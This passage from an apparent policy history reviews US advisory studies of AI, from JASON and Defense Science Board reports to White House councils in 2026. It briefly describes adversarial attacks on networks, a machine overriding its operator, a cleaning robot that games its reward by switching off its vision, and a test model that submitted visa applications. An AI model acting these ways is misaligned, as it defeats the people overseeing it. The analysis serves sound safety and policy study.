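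The claim that the fears were all about AGI is also too narrow, because the sponsor had understood the open letter to be about whether people could verify AI agents and keep them under control. JASON replied that verification was immature. It thus accepted one of the worries the sponsor drew from the letter, but treated the threat to humanity as a separate and much less respectable subject.

JASON had good reason to say that AGI research was small and slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reported that experts still generally expected AGI to be many decades away.

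The main question is whether general ability could come from mainstream deep learning rather than from the researchers who call their subject AGI. Slow progress among those researchers cannot settle this, because they may be using the wrong methods. JASON's history of the field includes two examples of an ability arriving from a different line of research than expected, though JASON used them to warn readers against mistaking a victory at a game for general intelligence. People once thought that playing chess well would require something like human thought, but in 1997 a very fast search program beat the world champion. A newspaper then predicted that a machine would need human-like intuition to win at Go, but AlphaGo won without any breakthrough in general cognition.

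Other passages in the report weaken the claim further. JASON noted that no machine could yet tell from a picture of a street musician whether a passer-by was going to leave a tip. But it saw "no clear, bright line" between that question and what machines could already do, and thought that a large enough record of human activities might enable a deep learning system to discuss it plausibly. It also observed that neural networks had been a neglected area for years before they came to dominate the field. One of the briefings, by Honglak Lee of the University of Michigan, was called "Deep Learning and General Intelligence".

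JASON also found that successes in AI kept shifting the boundary between AI and AGI. If people reclassify every ability as ordinary AI once a machine has it, no success will look like progress towards AGI, so a finding of "no sign of a revolution" is uninformative.

JASON had good reason to report that it saw no AGI coming. Most networks in 2016 did one job each and needed a large labelled data set to learn it, and nobody had shown that making them bigger would make them general. The panel also hedged by writing that deep learning "may" affect AGI only modestly. The limits of 2016 networks support a forecast of slow progress, but they do not show that people who worried about a longer period were uninformed. General-purpose language models later came out of mainstream deep learning.

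Some readers overstated JASON's conclusion. Motherboard titled its article *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, although JASON had made no such promise. In a summary for the Federation of American Scientists, Steven Aftergood went further than the panel by adding his own opinion that sentient machines "may be permanently in the realm of fiction".

### What the Pentagon should spend on AGI

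Although the sponsor had written in its request that "we must develop the science base" for AGI, JASON advised that the Pentagon's AGI portfolio "should be modest", without giving a figure. Its reasons were that the area was not advancing quickly and that the Pentagon did not need AGI. Officials hoped that AI would give American forces an edge over their strongest rivals through faster reactions, help with decisions, and crewed and uncrewed machines working together, but JASON thought none of this depended on AGI. It recommended significant support for AI that augments human performance.

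The recommendation about which research groups to fund follows from the evidence. It has almost no bearing on danger, because the ability a field seeks can be developed elsewhere even if the field is a poor investment for one department. JASON's advice to keep knowledgeable staff tracking the fastest-moving parts of AI was more useful for assessing danger, since those staff would have been watching deep learning. The Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI of all kinds rose from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $927 million in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service.

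### The engineering warning

The panel was far more worried about whether the armed forces could depend on neural networks. It grouped the missing qualities under the engineers' nickname "ilities", which included reliability, maintainability, verifiability, "debug-ability" (how easily someone can find and fix a fault) and "attackability" (how easily an enemy can exploit one). JASON borrowed a scheme from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, in which a technology begins as a craft, becomes a commercial product made by trial and error, and turns into professional engineering only once it has a science behind it. It put deep learning early in the commercial stage.

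JASON thought the difficulty might be built into the technology. Programmers can write the code that runs a network as carefully as any other code, but training sets the network's weights, which may number in the billions. Their values depend on the examples, the order in which the computer processes them and the training method. Two networks trained for the same job can agree on ordinary cases and disagree on rare ones, and nobody can work out from the weights how a network will respond to every possible input. Parnas had complained in 1985 that one wrong character could change everything a program did. A programmer could at least hope to find that character, but a network that makes a mistake may have no faulty line to correct.

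The panel's main example came from research by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues. A network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. The researchers calculated a pattern of pixel changes that would push the network towards a wrong answer, and added it to the photograph at a strength of 0.007. The new picture still looked like the same panda to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

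Such small changes can matter because their effects add up across a whole picture. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If someone raises each number that has a positive weight by 0.007 and lowers each of the others by the same amount, the total rises by 3,000,000 × 0.007 × 0.001 = 21. No single pixel looks different, but the total may have crossed the line between two labels. Real networks are more complicated, and JASON believed that they would always have pockets of wrong answers like this. A company might put up with such mistakes, but the panel thought they were probably intolerable in a defence system.

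Ordinary testing would miss many of these errors. Researchers usually hold back some of their data and measure the trained network's accuracy on it. But the data may not represent the real world, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish harmless errors from fatal ones. JASON told the Pentagon to write error rates into its requirements and to test systems in conditions beyond those they were expected to face. It gave the example of a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver and the others follow automatically. This would probably work on a highway, but problems would start when a traffic light changed with only half the trucks through, or when the driver took a wrong turn and every truck had to reverse.

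The panel did not always follow its own advice about caution. In its summary, it wrote that policy, more than technology, was now holding back self-driving cars. But in the chapter on military uses, it wrote that the cars' performance was only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions, and that autonomous military ground vehicles would take at least a decade of hard work. The chapter is more believable, given what the panel wrote elsewhere about rare cases.

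JASON proposed that the Pentagon support a discipline of AI engineering. It also suggested treating a neural network as one component of a larger system, in which other components supervise it. Supervision is easiest when a safe limit is simple to state, such as a maximum speed. It is much harder when the network's job is to recognize a target, because a supervisor that could reliably spot the network's mistakes would also need to be good at recognizing targets.

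The panel never connected this warning with its discussion of existential threat. If nobody can check how a network will behave outside its tests, people are safe from it mainly because it can do little or because they can still stop it. JASON's reassurance was therefore mostly a forecast that machines would stay limited, the part of the report with the weakest evidence.

Later reviewers repeatedly found the same engineering problem. A National Academies committee found that the Air Force had largely tested its AI by ad hoc methods. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) listed verification among the priorities for AI safety research, and Stuart Russell, one of JASON's briefers, helped plan that work. The New Lines Institute (2026) judged that general-purpose models still could not meet the standard for safety-critical uses.

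### The 2019 contract dispute and JASON's later work

JASON came close to shutting down two years after the AI study. In spring 2019 the Pentagon ordered MITRE to wind up the group's work by 30 April. Jim Cooper, a Democratic congressman who chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces, made the order public. On 25 April the journalist Matt Novak wrote that the group had hoped for a one-year extension and that he expected it to disband within days. That day the National Nuclear Security Administration offered JASON an eight-month contract. After Congress stepped in, the work returned to a Pentagon contract, and JASON survived another competition for it in 2020.

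JASON remained active after 2019, although some reference works still leave this unclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* lists two studies from January 2022, one on radiation-resistant electronics and one on privacy in the 2020 census. JASON finished its plutonium study in March 2026 and issued it through MITRE as before. The report's number, JSR-25-03, suggests the task dates from 2025. In May 2026 the Pentagon was looking for organizations that might bid to run the next JASON contract. A federal statute also requires the NNSA to seek another JASON assessment of plutonium ageing by 2030, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

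In December 2017, JASON published another study of AI, this one on health care, for the Department of Health and Human Services. It does not appear to have published again on AGI, though it may have returned to the subject in a classified report.

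## Defense Science Board task forces on autonomy

In June 2016, while JASON was hearing its briefings on AI, the Defense Science Board (DSB) sent the Pentagon a study of much the same technology. JASON mostly explained a field of research and judged how far it could go, while the DSB wanted the Pentagon to change what it bought and put more autonomy into military machines sooner. A DSB task force had given similar advice in 2012, and the board had backed autonomous vehicles as early as the 1980s.

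The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) lists 59 members, including two co-chairs. Fifteen were private consultants, nine were retired officers (two were both), and seven gave a civilian university as their employer. Most of the others worked for companies such as Boeing, Lockheed, Google and Amazon, or for laboratories and research centres that do government work. Between February and July 2015, the members heard 25 briefers, including Frank Kendall, the under secretary for acquisition, whose office had commissioned the study. The board addressed each of the study's 26 recommendations to particular offices and estimated the cost of all 15 that called for a new project or competition.

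### The 2012 case against "levels of autonomy"

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had pushed drones and bomb-disposal robots into service quickly, and the Pentagon asked the task force how to use autonomy "more aggressively". *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), by the co-chairs Murphy and Shields, says the task force also had to judge whether the technology was ready, what opportunities the armed services had missed, how autonomy would affect training and staffing, and how useful it might be to an enemy.

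The Defense Science Board task force report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) defined autonomy as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, within programmed limits, self-governing. By this definition, an ordinary autopilot has some autonomy. The task force complained that the word slowed the technology's adoption by making journalists and some military leaders picture computers taking uncontrolled action. In *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), the Federation of American Scientists joked that the board was not calling for the immediate development of Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

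The task force mainly criticized the practice of ranking machines by "levels of autonomy", from full human control to full computer control. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had devised the levels to describe how a person and a computer were sharing the work at a given moment. The military services had turned them into a series of development goals, each harder to engineer than the last.

The task force objected that a machine rarely operates at a single level of autonomy. A drone might hold its course by itself while one person steers its camera and another decides whether to fire, and this division of work may change several times during a flight. Ranking machines by level also drew attention to the computer and away from the crew. Managers added functions without asking what people would have to do as a result. The products were often "brittle", meaning that they worked well in expected conditions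 and badly in others, and some needed more staff than before.

The task force proposed that designers examine each system from three angles instead:

- **Who is using it.** A vehicle's operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions, and the computer could take over some of each.
- **When they are using it.** The right division of work during routine flight may be wrong when a target moves or the weather changes.
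- **What the whole system gives up.** The task force named five trade-offs. For example, tuning software for familiar situations makes it more precise but also more brittle, and a very efficient planning program can lock its users into the wrong plan.

The framework was meant to make designers' choices visible and left open which decisions a computer may make. It had some influence. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the task force's definition and framework to an industry conference. Bornstein led the Pentagon group that coordinated research on autonomy and was an executive secretary of the DSB's 2016 study.

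### Trust and testing

Commanders and operators often doubted that autonomous systems would work as intended in every situation. Lawfare's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* quoted the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who wrote of a "cloud of distrust and misunderstanding" over the robots the Pentagon already had.

The Defense Science Board blamed part of this distrust on misunderstanding, but its own findings suggest that much of it was reasonable. Troops had often first learned to use the machines in combat. No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it reached the field. The task force also cited research on friendly-fire deaths, including work on the Patriot missile system in the second Gulf War, as evidence that more autonomous systems can fail in new ways.

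Testing was difficult because the Pentagon's testers were used to checking every requirement and every path through a program. Large programs have too many to check, as David Parnas had argued about missile defence in 1985. Autonomous software may also respond differently to situations that look the same to a tester. The task force had no ready answer and asked for a research programme on how to choose test cases, measure operators' trust, and show operators the basis for a machine's decisions.

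The task force did not want to delay every autonomous function until that research was finished. It found that the services were underusing several proven ones, such as automatic take-off and landing, and automatic return to base when a drone loses contact. Its position was sensible because these functions are narrow and a tester can define success fairly exactly.

The task force also found little evidence that anyone was planning for enemies with autonomous machines, although more than 50 countries had bought surveillance drones. It recommended war games in which the enemy did not have to follow American rules of engagement.

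### The "tipping point" of 2016

The 2016 panel defined autonomy more strictly. An autonomous machine had to devise courses of action and choose among them to reach its goals, while one that followed fixed rules without deviation counted as automated. An autopilot that only held a set course would no longer qualify as autonomous. Neither panel used "autonomous" to mean that a machine sets its own goals.

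The Defense Science Board concluded that autonomy, helped by advances in AI, had reached a "tipping point" in value. The members admitted that this was hard to quantify and gave no measure of it. Most of their evidence was commercial. American and Japanese companies had invested more than $2 billion in autonomous systems in 2014, card companies used automated tools to spot fraud within 10 milliseconds, and Amazon used robots to move goods around its warehouses.

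The panel gave good reasons why this commercial success might not carry over to war. A company can arrange a warehouse to suit its robots and leave the hardest jobs to people, and it seldom faces an opponent trying to make the robots fail. The commercial evidence was therefore much stronger for supply and data analysis than for combat. The Pentagon's record was also less advanced than the phrase suggests, because most of its unmanned vehicles were still under remote control.

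The panel's argument for speed relied heavily on what rivals could buy or were building. Anyone could pay $400 on the Chinese website Alibaba for a quadcopter that flew itself and carried a kilogram. China was testing an underwater vehicle, the Haiyan, with a range of 1,000 kilometres and an endurance of 30 days. The members expected many potential enemies to put fewer limits on lethal machines than the United States did. They wanted a permanent team to study how to defeat enemy autonomous systems, and training exercises against opposing forces equipped with them. Kendall agreed about the urgency, writing in a cover memo quoted by Inside Defense (2016) that adversaries were developing autonomous systems "at a rapid rate".

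To persuade the services, the panel proposed ten pilot projects that it thought could start immediately:

| Project | What it would do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack warning | Combine secret and public data to spot attacks | $50 million over three years |
| Onboard sensing | Let aircraft sort their own surveillance data and send only what matters | $80 million over three years |
| Seized media | Extract intelligence from captured phones and computers within hours or days | $20–30 million over two to three years |
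| Radio spectrum | Let military systems share and defend frequencies automatically | $580 million for two programmes, of three and five years |
| Mine clearance | Find and destroy sea mines without sending sailors into the minefield | $180 million over three years |
| Cyber response | Detect and block attacks in real time | $100–150 million over two to three years |
| Offensive mining | Release small underwater vehicles that hunt enemy ships | $60 million over three years |
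| Support for ground troops | Give small units a shared group of at least ten drones | $40 million over three years |
| Predictive logistics | Plan supplies from records of earlier missions | $10 million over two years |
| Movable warehouse | Deploy a robotic warehouse with trained staff | $30 million over three years |

The estimates total about $1.2 billion. Most of the projects involved no weapons, though the underwater minefield was lethal and the drones for ground troops would eventually carry out strikes. The panel considered its advice on testing, staffing and management more important and urgent than any single programme.

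### Six barriers to trust

The Defense Science Board put trust at the centre of the 2016 study. It was careful to say that people can trust a machine too much as well as too little, and that either mistake leads them to misuse it. It named six barriers:

- The machine may sense and reason in ways very unlike a person's. The panel gave deep neural networks as an example.
- It may not notice that its surroundings have changed or that it is operating outside the conditions its designers assumed.
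- People may be unable to see what it is doing, predict it, stop it, or reconstruct its reasons afterwards.
- People and machines may have different goals. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was trying to abort the landing.
- Poor controls and displays can slow communication when time is short.
- A machine that learns may outgrow the tests it passed.

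The last barrier was newer and harder than the problems of 2012, because a test result applies only to the software as it was on the day of the test. The panel recommended testing throughout a system's life, first in thousands of simulated scenarios and then in live trials of the most demanding cases.

This would catch many common faults but give weak protection against rare ones. If a system gets through 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios without a serious failure, a standard statistical rule lets testers be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000, so it could still fail about ten times in 10,000 uses. This estimate also assumes that the scenarios resemble real battles, in which an enemy looks for situations the testers missed.

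### How far the panel considered catastrophe

Steven Aftergood wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* that the board had not considered catastrophic failures of autonomous technology in any depth. The board's study largely supports this.

The Defense Science Board wrote about "high-regret" outcomes, such as hitting civilians or friendly troops, and proposed safeguards against them. Independent "red teams" would attack each design at every stage, a recorder would preserve the machine's reasoning, and an onboard simulator could test a command and block it if the result would break the rules. The panel also worried a good deal about hackers. The proposed safeguards make a failure less likely or easier to catch, but the study contains very little about how large a failure could become, or how many machines could fail together because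 they run the same software, which had also worried Parnas.

The omission is clearest in the proposal for automated cyber response. The proposed system would choose countermeasures and, where law and policy allowed, carry them out by itself, including against the attacker's equipment. The panel wanted a demonstration that the unintended consequences were "acceptable" but did not say what would be acceptable. Elsewhere it imagined an autonomous system running a "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons". It did not examine what would happen if both sides had such a system and the exchange escalated before anyone could stop it.

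Human supervision was the usual answer to such worries, and the 2012 task force had stressed that people supervise all autonomous systems at some level. But the 2016 panel said it was well documented that people cannot suddenly take over from a machine and diagnose a complicated problem. It suggested that machines provide better explanations, but these would help only if people had time to read them.

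The panel came closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on cyber security. Designers might let a machine take over from its operator if the operator's orders are contradictory or the machine calculates that its own decision would be better. People would then call the machine "out of control", which the panel described as "literally correct, but emotionally loaded". The panel then immediately discussed how an enemy might attack such a system.

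The DSB study cited Stephen Hawking's warning about AI, which JASON would dispute a few months later, and an open letter from AI researchers on autonomous weapons. The DSB treated the warnings as a possible cause of a backlash against harmless military uses, without examining whether they were right. It recommended that every autonomous programme have a plan for communicating with the public.

The best defence of the panel is that nobody had asked it about catastrophe. Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* reported that the panel was told to find the problems that stood in the way of "greater operational use of autonomy across all warfighting domains". The panel thought useful machines could be built without solving general intelligence, and a mine-clearing vehicle that fails does not threaten civilization. Delay would also keep people in danger, since the Navy's existing minehunting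 ships each took more than 80 people into the minefield. The Pentagon had also issued a directive in November 2012 that required a more rigorous review before anyone developed an autonomous lethal weapon.

This defence is strong for most of the pilot projects but weaker for the study as a whole, because the instructions covered policy problems as well as engineering ones, and the panel wrote that a decision to deploy must rest on trust that no high-regret consequences will follow. The panel also considered abilities well beyond those of 2016 machines. Its chart included judgement, general-purpose reasoning and "goal definition" among the abilities that might arrive in the long term, but the panel did not discuss the risks of a machine that defines its own goals.

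### The merger of 2026

On 29 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth approved merging the DSB and the Defense Innovation Board into the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The War Department said the merger ended an era of "indecisive overlapping groups" and promised that the new board would work quickly.

Before the merger, the DSB had mainly argued for faster adoption and better testing of AI, while the Defense Innovation Board had proposed the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Defense One noted that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy did not mention those principles and directed officials to write "any lawful use" language into contracts. The strategy came out in the same month as the merger, but that does not show that one caused the other.

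The Pentagon appointed the new board's first members in May. According to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the board scheduled a meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, from 12 to 14 May, closed to the public. The magazine Aerospace America later reported that a Senate committee wanted to establish the board in law and have it work on "pressing and complex technology problems", as well as research, manufacturing and procurement. A failed vote had stalled the bill. The proposed remit is broad enough to include AI, but few details of the board's work were public, and it was unclear whether the Pentagon had asked it to study AI.

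## White House reports and councils, 2016 to 2026

In the summer of 2016 the White House was also preparing a report on civilian AI policy. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* treated superhuman machines as a real possibility more readily than JASON had, but it recommended almost no change in government policy because of them. In 2023 President Joe Biden asked PCAST, the president's council of outside scientists and executives, for a report on AI in research. In October 2026 a White House task force asked the council for a report on AI's risks.

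### The 2016 forecast

Government officials wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, set up a subcommittee on AI in May 2016 with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and from seven White House offices. Because all the members were federal employees, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) did not require the subcommittee to meet in public. The White House science office still sought outside views. It held five public workshops between May and July, which drew more than 2,000 people, and published the 161 responses to a request for written comments.

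"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" defined general AI as a future system whose behaviour would seem at least as intelligent as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". This was clearer than JASON's usage because it described an ability rather than a group of researchers. The report predicted that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In the cover letter, President Barack Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and the government's chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called its arrival "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before late 2036.

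Their main reason was that each successful use of AI had needed its own methods, and decades of attempts to broaden those methods had made little headway. They also pointed to a long history of overoptimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. But they also reported that image recognition had improved faster than experts had expected. In a well-known contest, the best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people.

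*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributed its forecast to a consensus of private-sector experts. It cited no survey as evidence of that consensus, and a footnote put the range of expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. The report also described a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave general AI at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. Spreading a 50 per cent chance evenly over the 24 years from 2016 to 2040 gives a chance of about 42 per cent by 2036 (20 ÷ 24 × 50), which is too high to call "very unlikely". The report called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding is a fair reason to distrust the survey, but it is an equally good reason to distrust the report's own forecast.

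### Long-term fears and current policy

"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" (2016) described how a machine that could design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion", after which people could lose control of their future or even die out. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argued that in the near and medium term the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not long-term fears about superintelligent AI were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and pay for research on more advanced systems and how to manage them. On this reasoning, the government could act without first settling how likely a disaster was.

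The best support for this comes from the research problems the authors chose to describe. They took them from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh. The paper imagines a cleaning robot and asks how to prevent five kinds of trouble:

- The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
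- It has to tell rubbish from lost property, but its owners cannot check every item.
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- It applies habits it learned in a factory to an office, where they are dangerous.

In several of these cases, the robot pursues its assigned goal in a way nobody wanted, and a much more powerful machine might do the same. Research on the cleaning robot could therefore be useful whichever forecast is right.

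But the report didn't compare the policies that the two views would call for. Someone who took the fears seriously might have wanted companies to tell the government about their most capable systems, or wanted limits on what they could build, and neither measure makes much sense if the fears are baseless. The two sets of policies also differ more as general AI gets closer, so the argument depends on the 20-year forecast more than it seems to. The report did qualify its claim by limiting it to the near and medium term, and by saying that prudence called for "some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence.

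*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was stricter about present-day systems. It said that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. It proposed no general way to enforce this, preferring to adapt existing rules, such as those for cars and drones. Most people who submitted comments also opposed broad regulation of AI research at that stage.

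### What the government was to watch for

Since the authors expected decades of warning, they needed a way to notice if they were wrong. They proposed that the subcommittee track milestones, update the list as expert opinion changed and report regularly to senior officials. The government would also follow progress abroad. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three signs that general AI might be approaching:

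| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| One system handles broader and less structured tasks | A robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person |
| One method replaces several separate ones | A single method that covers uses which used to need different methods |
| Researchers solve a specific hard problem, such as transfer learning (reusing what a system has learned on a new task) | A model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then quickly picks up Chinese-to-French translation or writing Russian poetry |

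The report also recommended repeated surveys of experts. It described two other methods as promising: prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and the study of trends in publications and patents.

The examples of transfer learning were well chosen, since general-purpose language models now translate between many languages and write poetry. The weak point was access to information. Universities and companies published most of their basic research in 2016, but *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* warned that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow. It recommended that industry keep the government informed, including about milestones it expected to reach soon. This was voluntary, so it would work least well if companies did become more secretive.

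A companion document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) from the National Science and Technology Council, set seven priorities for federal research, including the safety and security of AI systems. Individual agencies would pursue the priorities within their own missions and budgets, and the plan did not set their research agendas.

### How safety researchers received it

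*White House submissions and report on AI safety*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called the White House report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on managing longer-term capabilities. The White House still wanted that risk to have little effect on policy, but MIRI's field was small, and its subject was now listed among those the government should fund. The White House report also cited one of MIRI's own papers, on the poor record of AI predictions.

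Opinion was divided in the public comments that MIRI collected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed research on four problems, including how to stop a machine from resisting shutdown. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security, where people routinely try to break their own systems. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

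The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, reported that most researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, and it did not want fear of it to hold back research. But it warned that AI systems could make decisions faster, and on a larger scale, than people could monitor, and suggested that the government consider limiting that speed and scale in some settings. This proposal addressed loss of control without assuming that superintelligence was possible, and it went further than the White House did.

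Obama largely agreed with his officials. He said in an interview with *Wired* that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He also saw some value in benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. If it was three or five decades away, he thought, later generations were "going to be able to see it coming and figure it out".

### PCAST under President Biden

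PCAST met with Biden in 2023 to discuss how AI was changing research. That October he signed an executive order on AI that directed the council to report on AI's potential role in research on major social and global problems. The order assigned other bodies questions including AI's effects on national security, education and jobs.

The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene led the AI working group that carried out the task. They presented its report, *Supercharging Research*, on 23 April 2024 in an hour-long meeting that anyone could watch online, and the council accepted it unanimously. The Federal Register notice of the meeting, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024), confirms that the report was meant to fulfil Biden's order.

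The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), record Tao's description of eight fields that AI was transforming. AI had predicted millions of new stable materials, for example, and had sped up parts of weather and climate modelling by up to a thousand times. The group aimed to help human scientists rather than replace them, to use AI responsibly, and to share data and computing power more widely. It urged Congress to fully fund the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and was then running as a small pilot on donated equipment.

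The members and the working group raised a number of risks, mostly to the quality and fairness of science:

| Risk | What the group or individual members proposed |
|---|---|
| Wrong results | Check outputs by other means, such as laboratory experiments or computer-checked proofs |
| Bias against some groups | Measure it and correct for it |
| Exposure of private data | Anonymize the data, or train on artificial data |
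| High use of energy and computing power | Build smaller models and share them |
| Dependence on a few companies | Support open models and a shared public infrastructure |
| Tampering with open models | Sign models cryptographically so that users can detect changes |
| Misuse in biology | Leave it to other federal offices, which were working on how to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

Some members had doubts about AI. Its predictions of new materials were among Tao's leading examples, but Greene said that nobody in her branch of materials physics believed Google DeepMind's discoveries would help them find new materials. The physicist Saul Perlmutter worried that AI would make people "armed but dangerous", able to produce what looked like real analysis while answering the wrong question. Another member, William Press, was less worried. He had asked a language model to write a program for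 analysing census data and then to write a check on that program for bias, and he took this as a sign that AI tools could check themselves. This is weak evidence, because a model checking its own work may miss the same things it got wrong the first time.

The minutes contain no discussion of general AI, loss of control or extinction. By then AI researchers were openly debating all three, and the statement on extinction risk signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis was almost a year old. The remit explains most of the omission, since Biden had asked how AI could help research, but it did not strictly exclude these subjects. The working group hoped that scientists would one day direct networks of linked AI assistants, so how to keep those networks under control was also a question about research.

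### The 2026 request for a report on risk

President Donald Trump re-established PCAST for his second term to make recommendations on "strengthening American leadership in science and technology" (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). In February 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee and other members of Congress wrote to the council's chairs, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, about research funding and openness about PCAST (Foushee, 2026). The first members joined in March (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026).

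On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The next day the federal standards agency updated a 2017 web page on AI, which is now titled *Super intelligence*. The change makes official documents harder to compare. In 2016 the White House used "super-intelligent" for hypothetical machines beyond human understanding or control, and now it uses almost the same word for any AI. Readers of a future report on the risks of "super intelligence" will have to work out whether the term refers to an ordinary chatbot or a machine that can outthink every human.

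That month, Trump and the heads of AI companies also signed an accord that he called "morally binding". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that he had met the leaders of the largest AI companies a week earlier. The task force consists of cabinet members, other Trump appointees and White House staff. It was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*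 (2026).

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report from PCAST on AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, listed the three areas the report would cover:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes
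- "model control and accountability"

This question was much more directly about danger than the one Biden had given the council, though the task force announced only these headings. "Model control" could mean keeping AI systems from acting against people's wishes, or it could mean controlling who can use and copy them. Officials probably had the first meaning at least partly in mind. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case concerned a test model from the company Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting such incidents to the government, and one of the leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, was to build a system for those reports. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The three headings leave out jobs, privacy and fairness, which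 had taken up much of the 2016 report.

PCAST was due to meet on 6 November to advise the task force, according to the meeting announcement, but the administration cancelled the meeting that day. The Energy Department, which funds PCAST, briefly listed 13 November as the new date on its website and then withdrew it by email, according to Sunil (2026), in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, linked the cancellation to the Democrats' victories in that week's midterm elections, and Sunil mentioned a fall in technology shares. Either explanation fits the timing, but the timing alone does not establish the cause.

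By early December there was no public sign of a new date, a draft or a final report. The task force's 120 days end on about 12 February 2027. PCAST does not seem to have a separate deadline, but FACA normally requires 15 days' notice of its meetings. To approve a report at a meeting before the task force's 120 days end, PCAST would have to announce the meeting by late January.

### Access to the president

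A council like PCAST can take its findings directly to the president, whereas JASON and the Defense Science Board could only hope that a Pentagon official would pass their advice up. In November 2024 one of PCAST's chairs, the geophysicist Maria Zuber, reminded members that they had discussed AI with Biden several times. According to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), she thought this put them in a good position to argue for more research money. A group of senators wanted $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence at the time.

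A presidential science council may follow the president's programme, because the president or his staff choose its members and its question and can postpone its meetings. Biden asked his council what AI could do for research, and it replied with a plan to expand AI in research. There is no evidence that anyone pressed the members to reach that answer, and many scientists outside government would have agreed with it. But a council can stay within the president's programme without being pressed, if it accepts the question as given.

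The risk was greater in 2026, because Trump had already decided how he wanted to deal with AI companies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had also asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, an independent division that tests AI for the government, to report informally to a White House office. If PCAST relies on the centre's work for evidence about model control, both the evidence and the advice will come from people who answer to the White House.

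PCAST's closeness to Trump could also give an unwelcome finding more force. He could easily dismiss a call for binding rules from Democrats in Congress, but it would be harder to dismiss one from a council he had picked himself, which included the heads of several large technology companies.

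## The National Security Commission on AI and the call for an AGI programme

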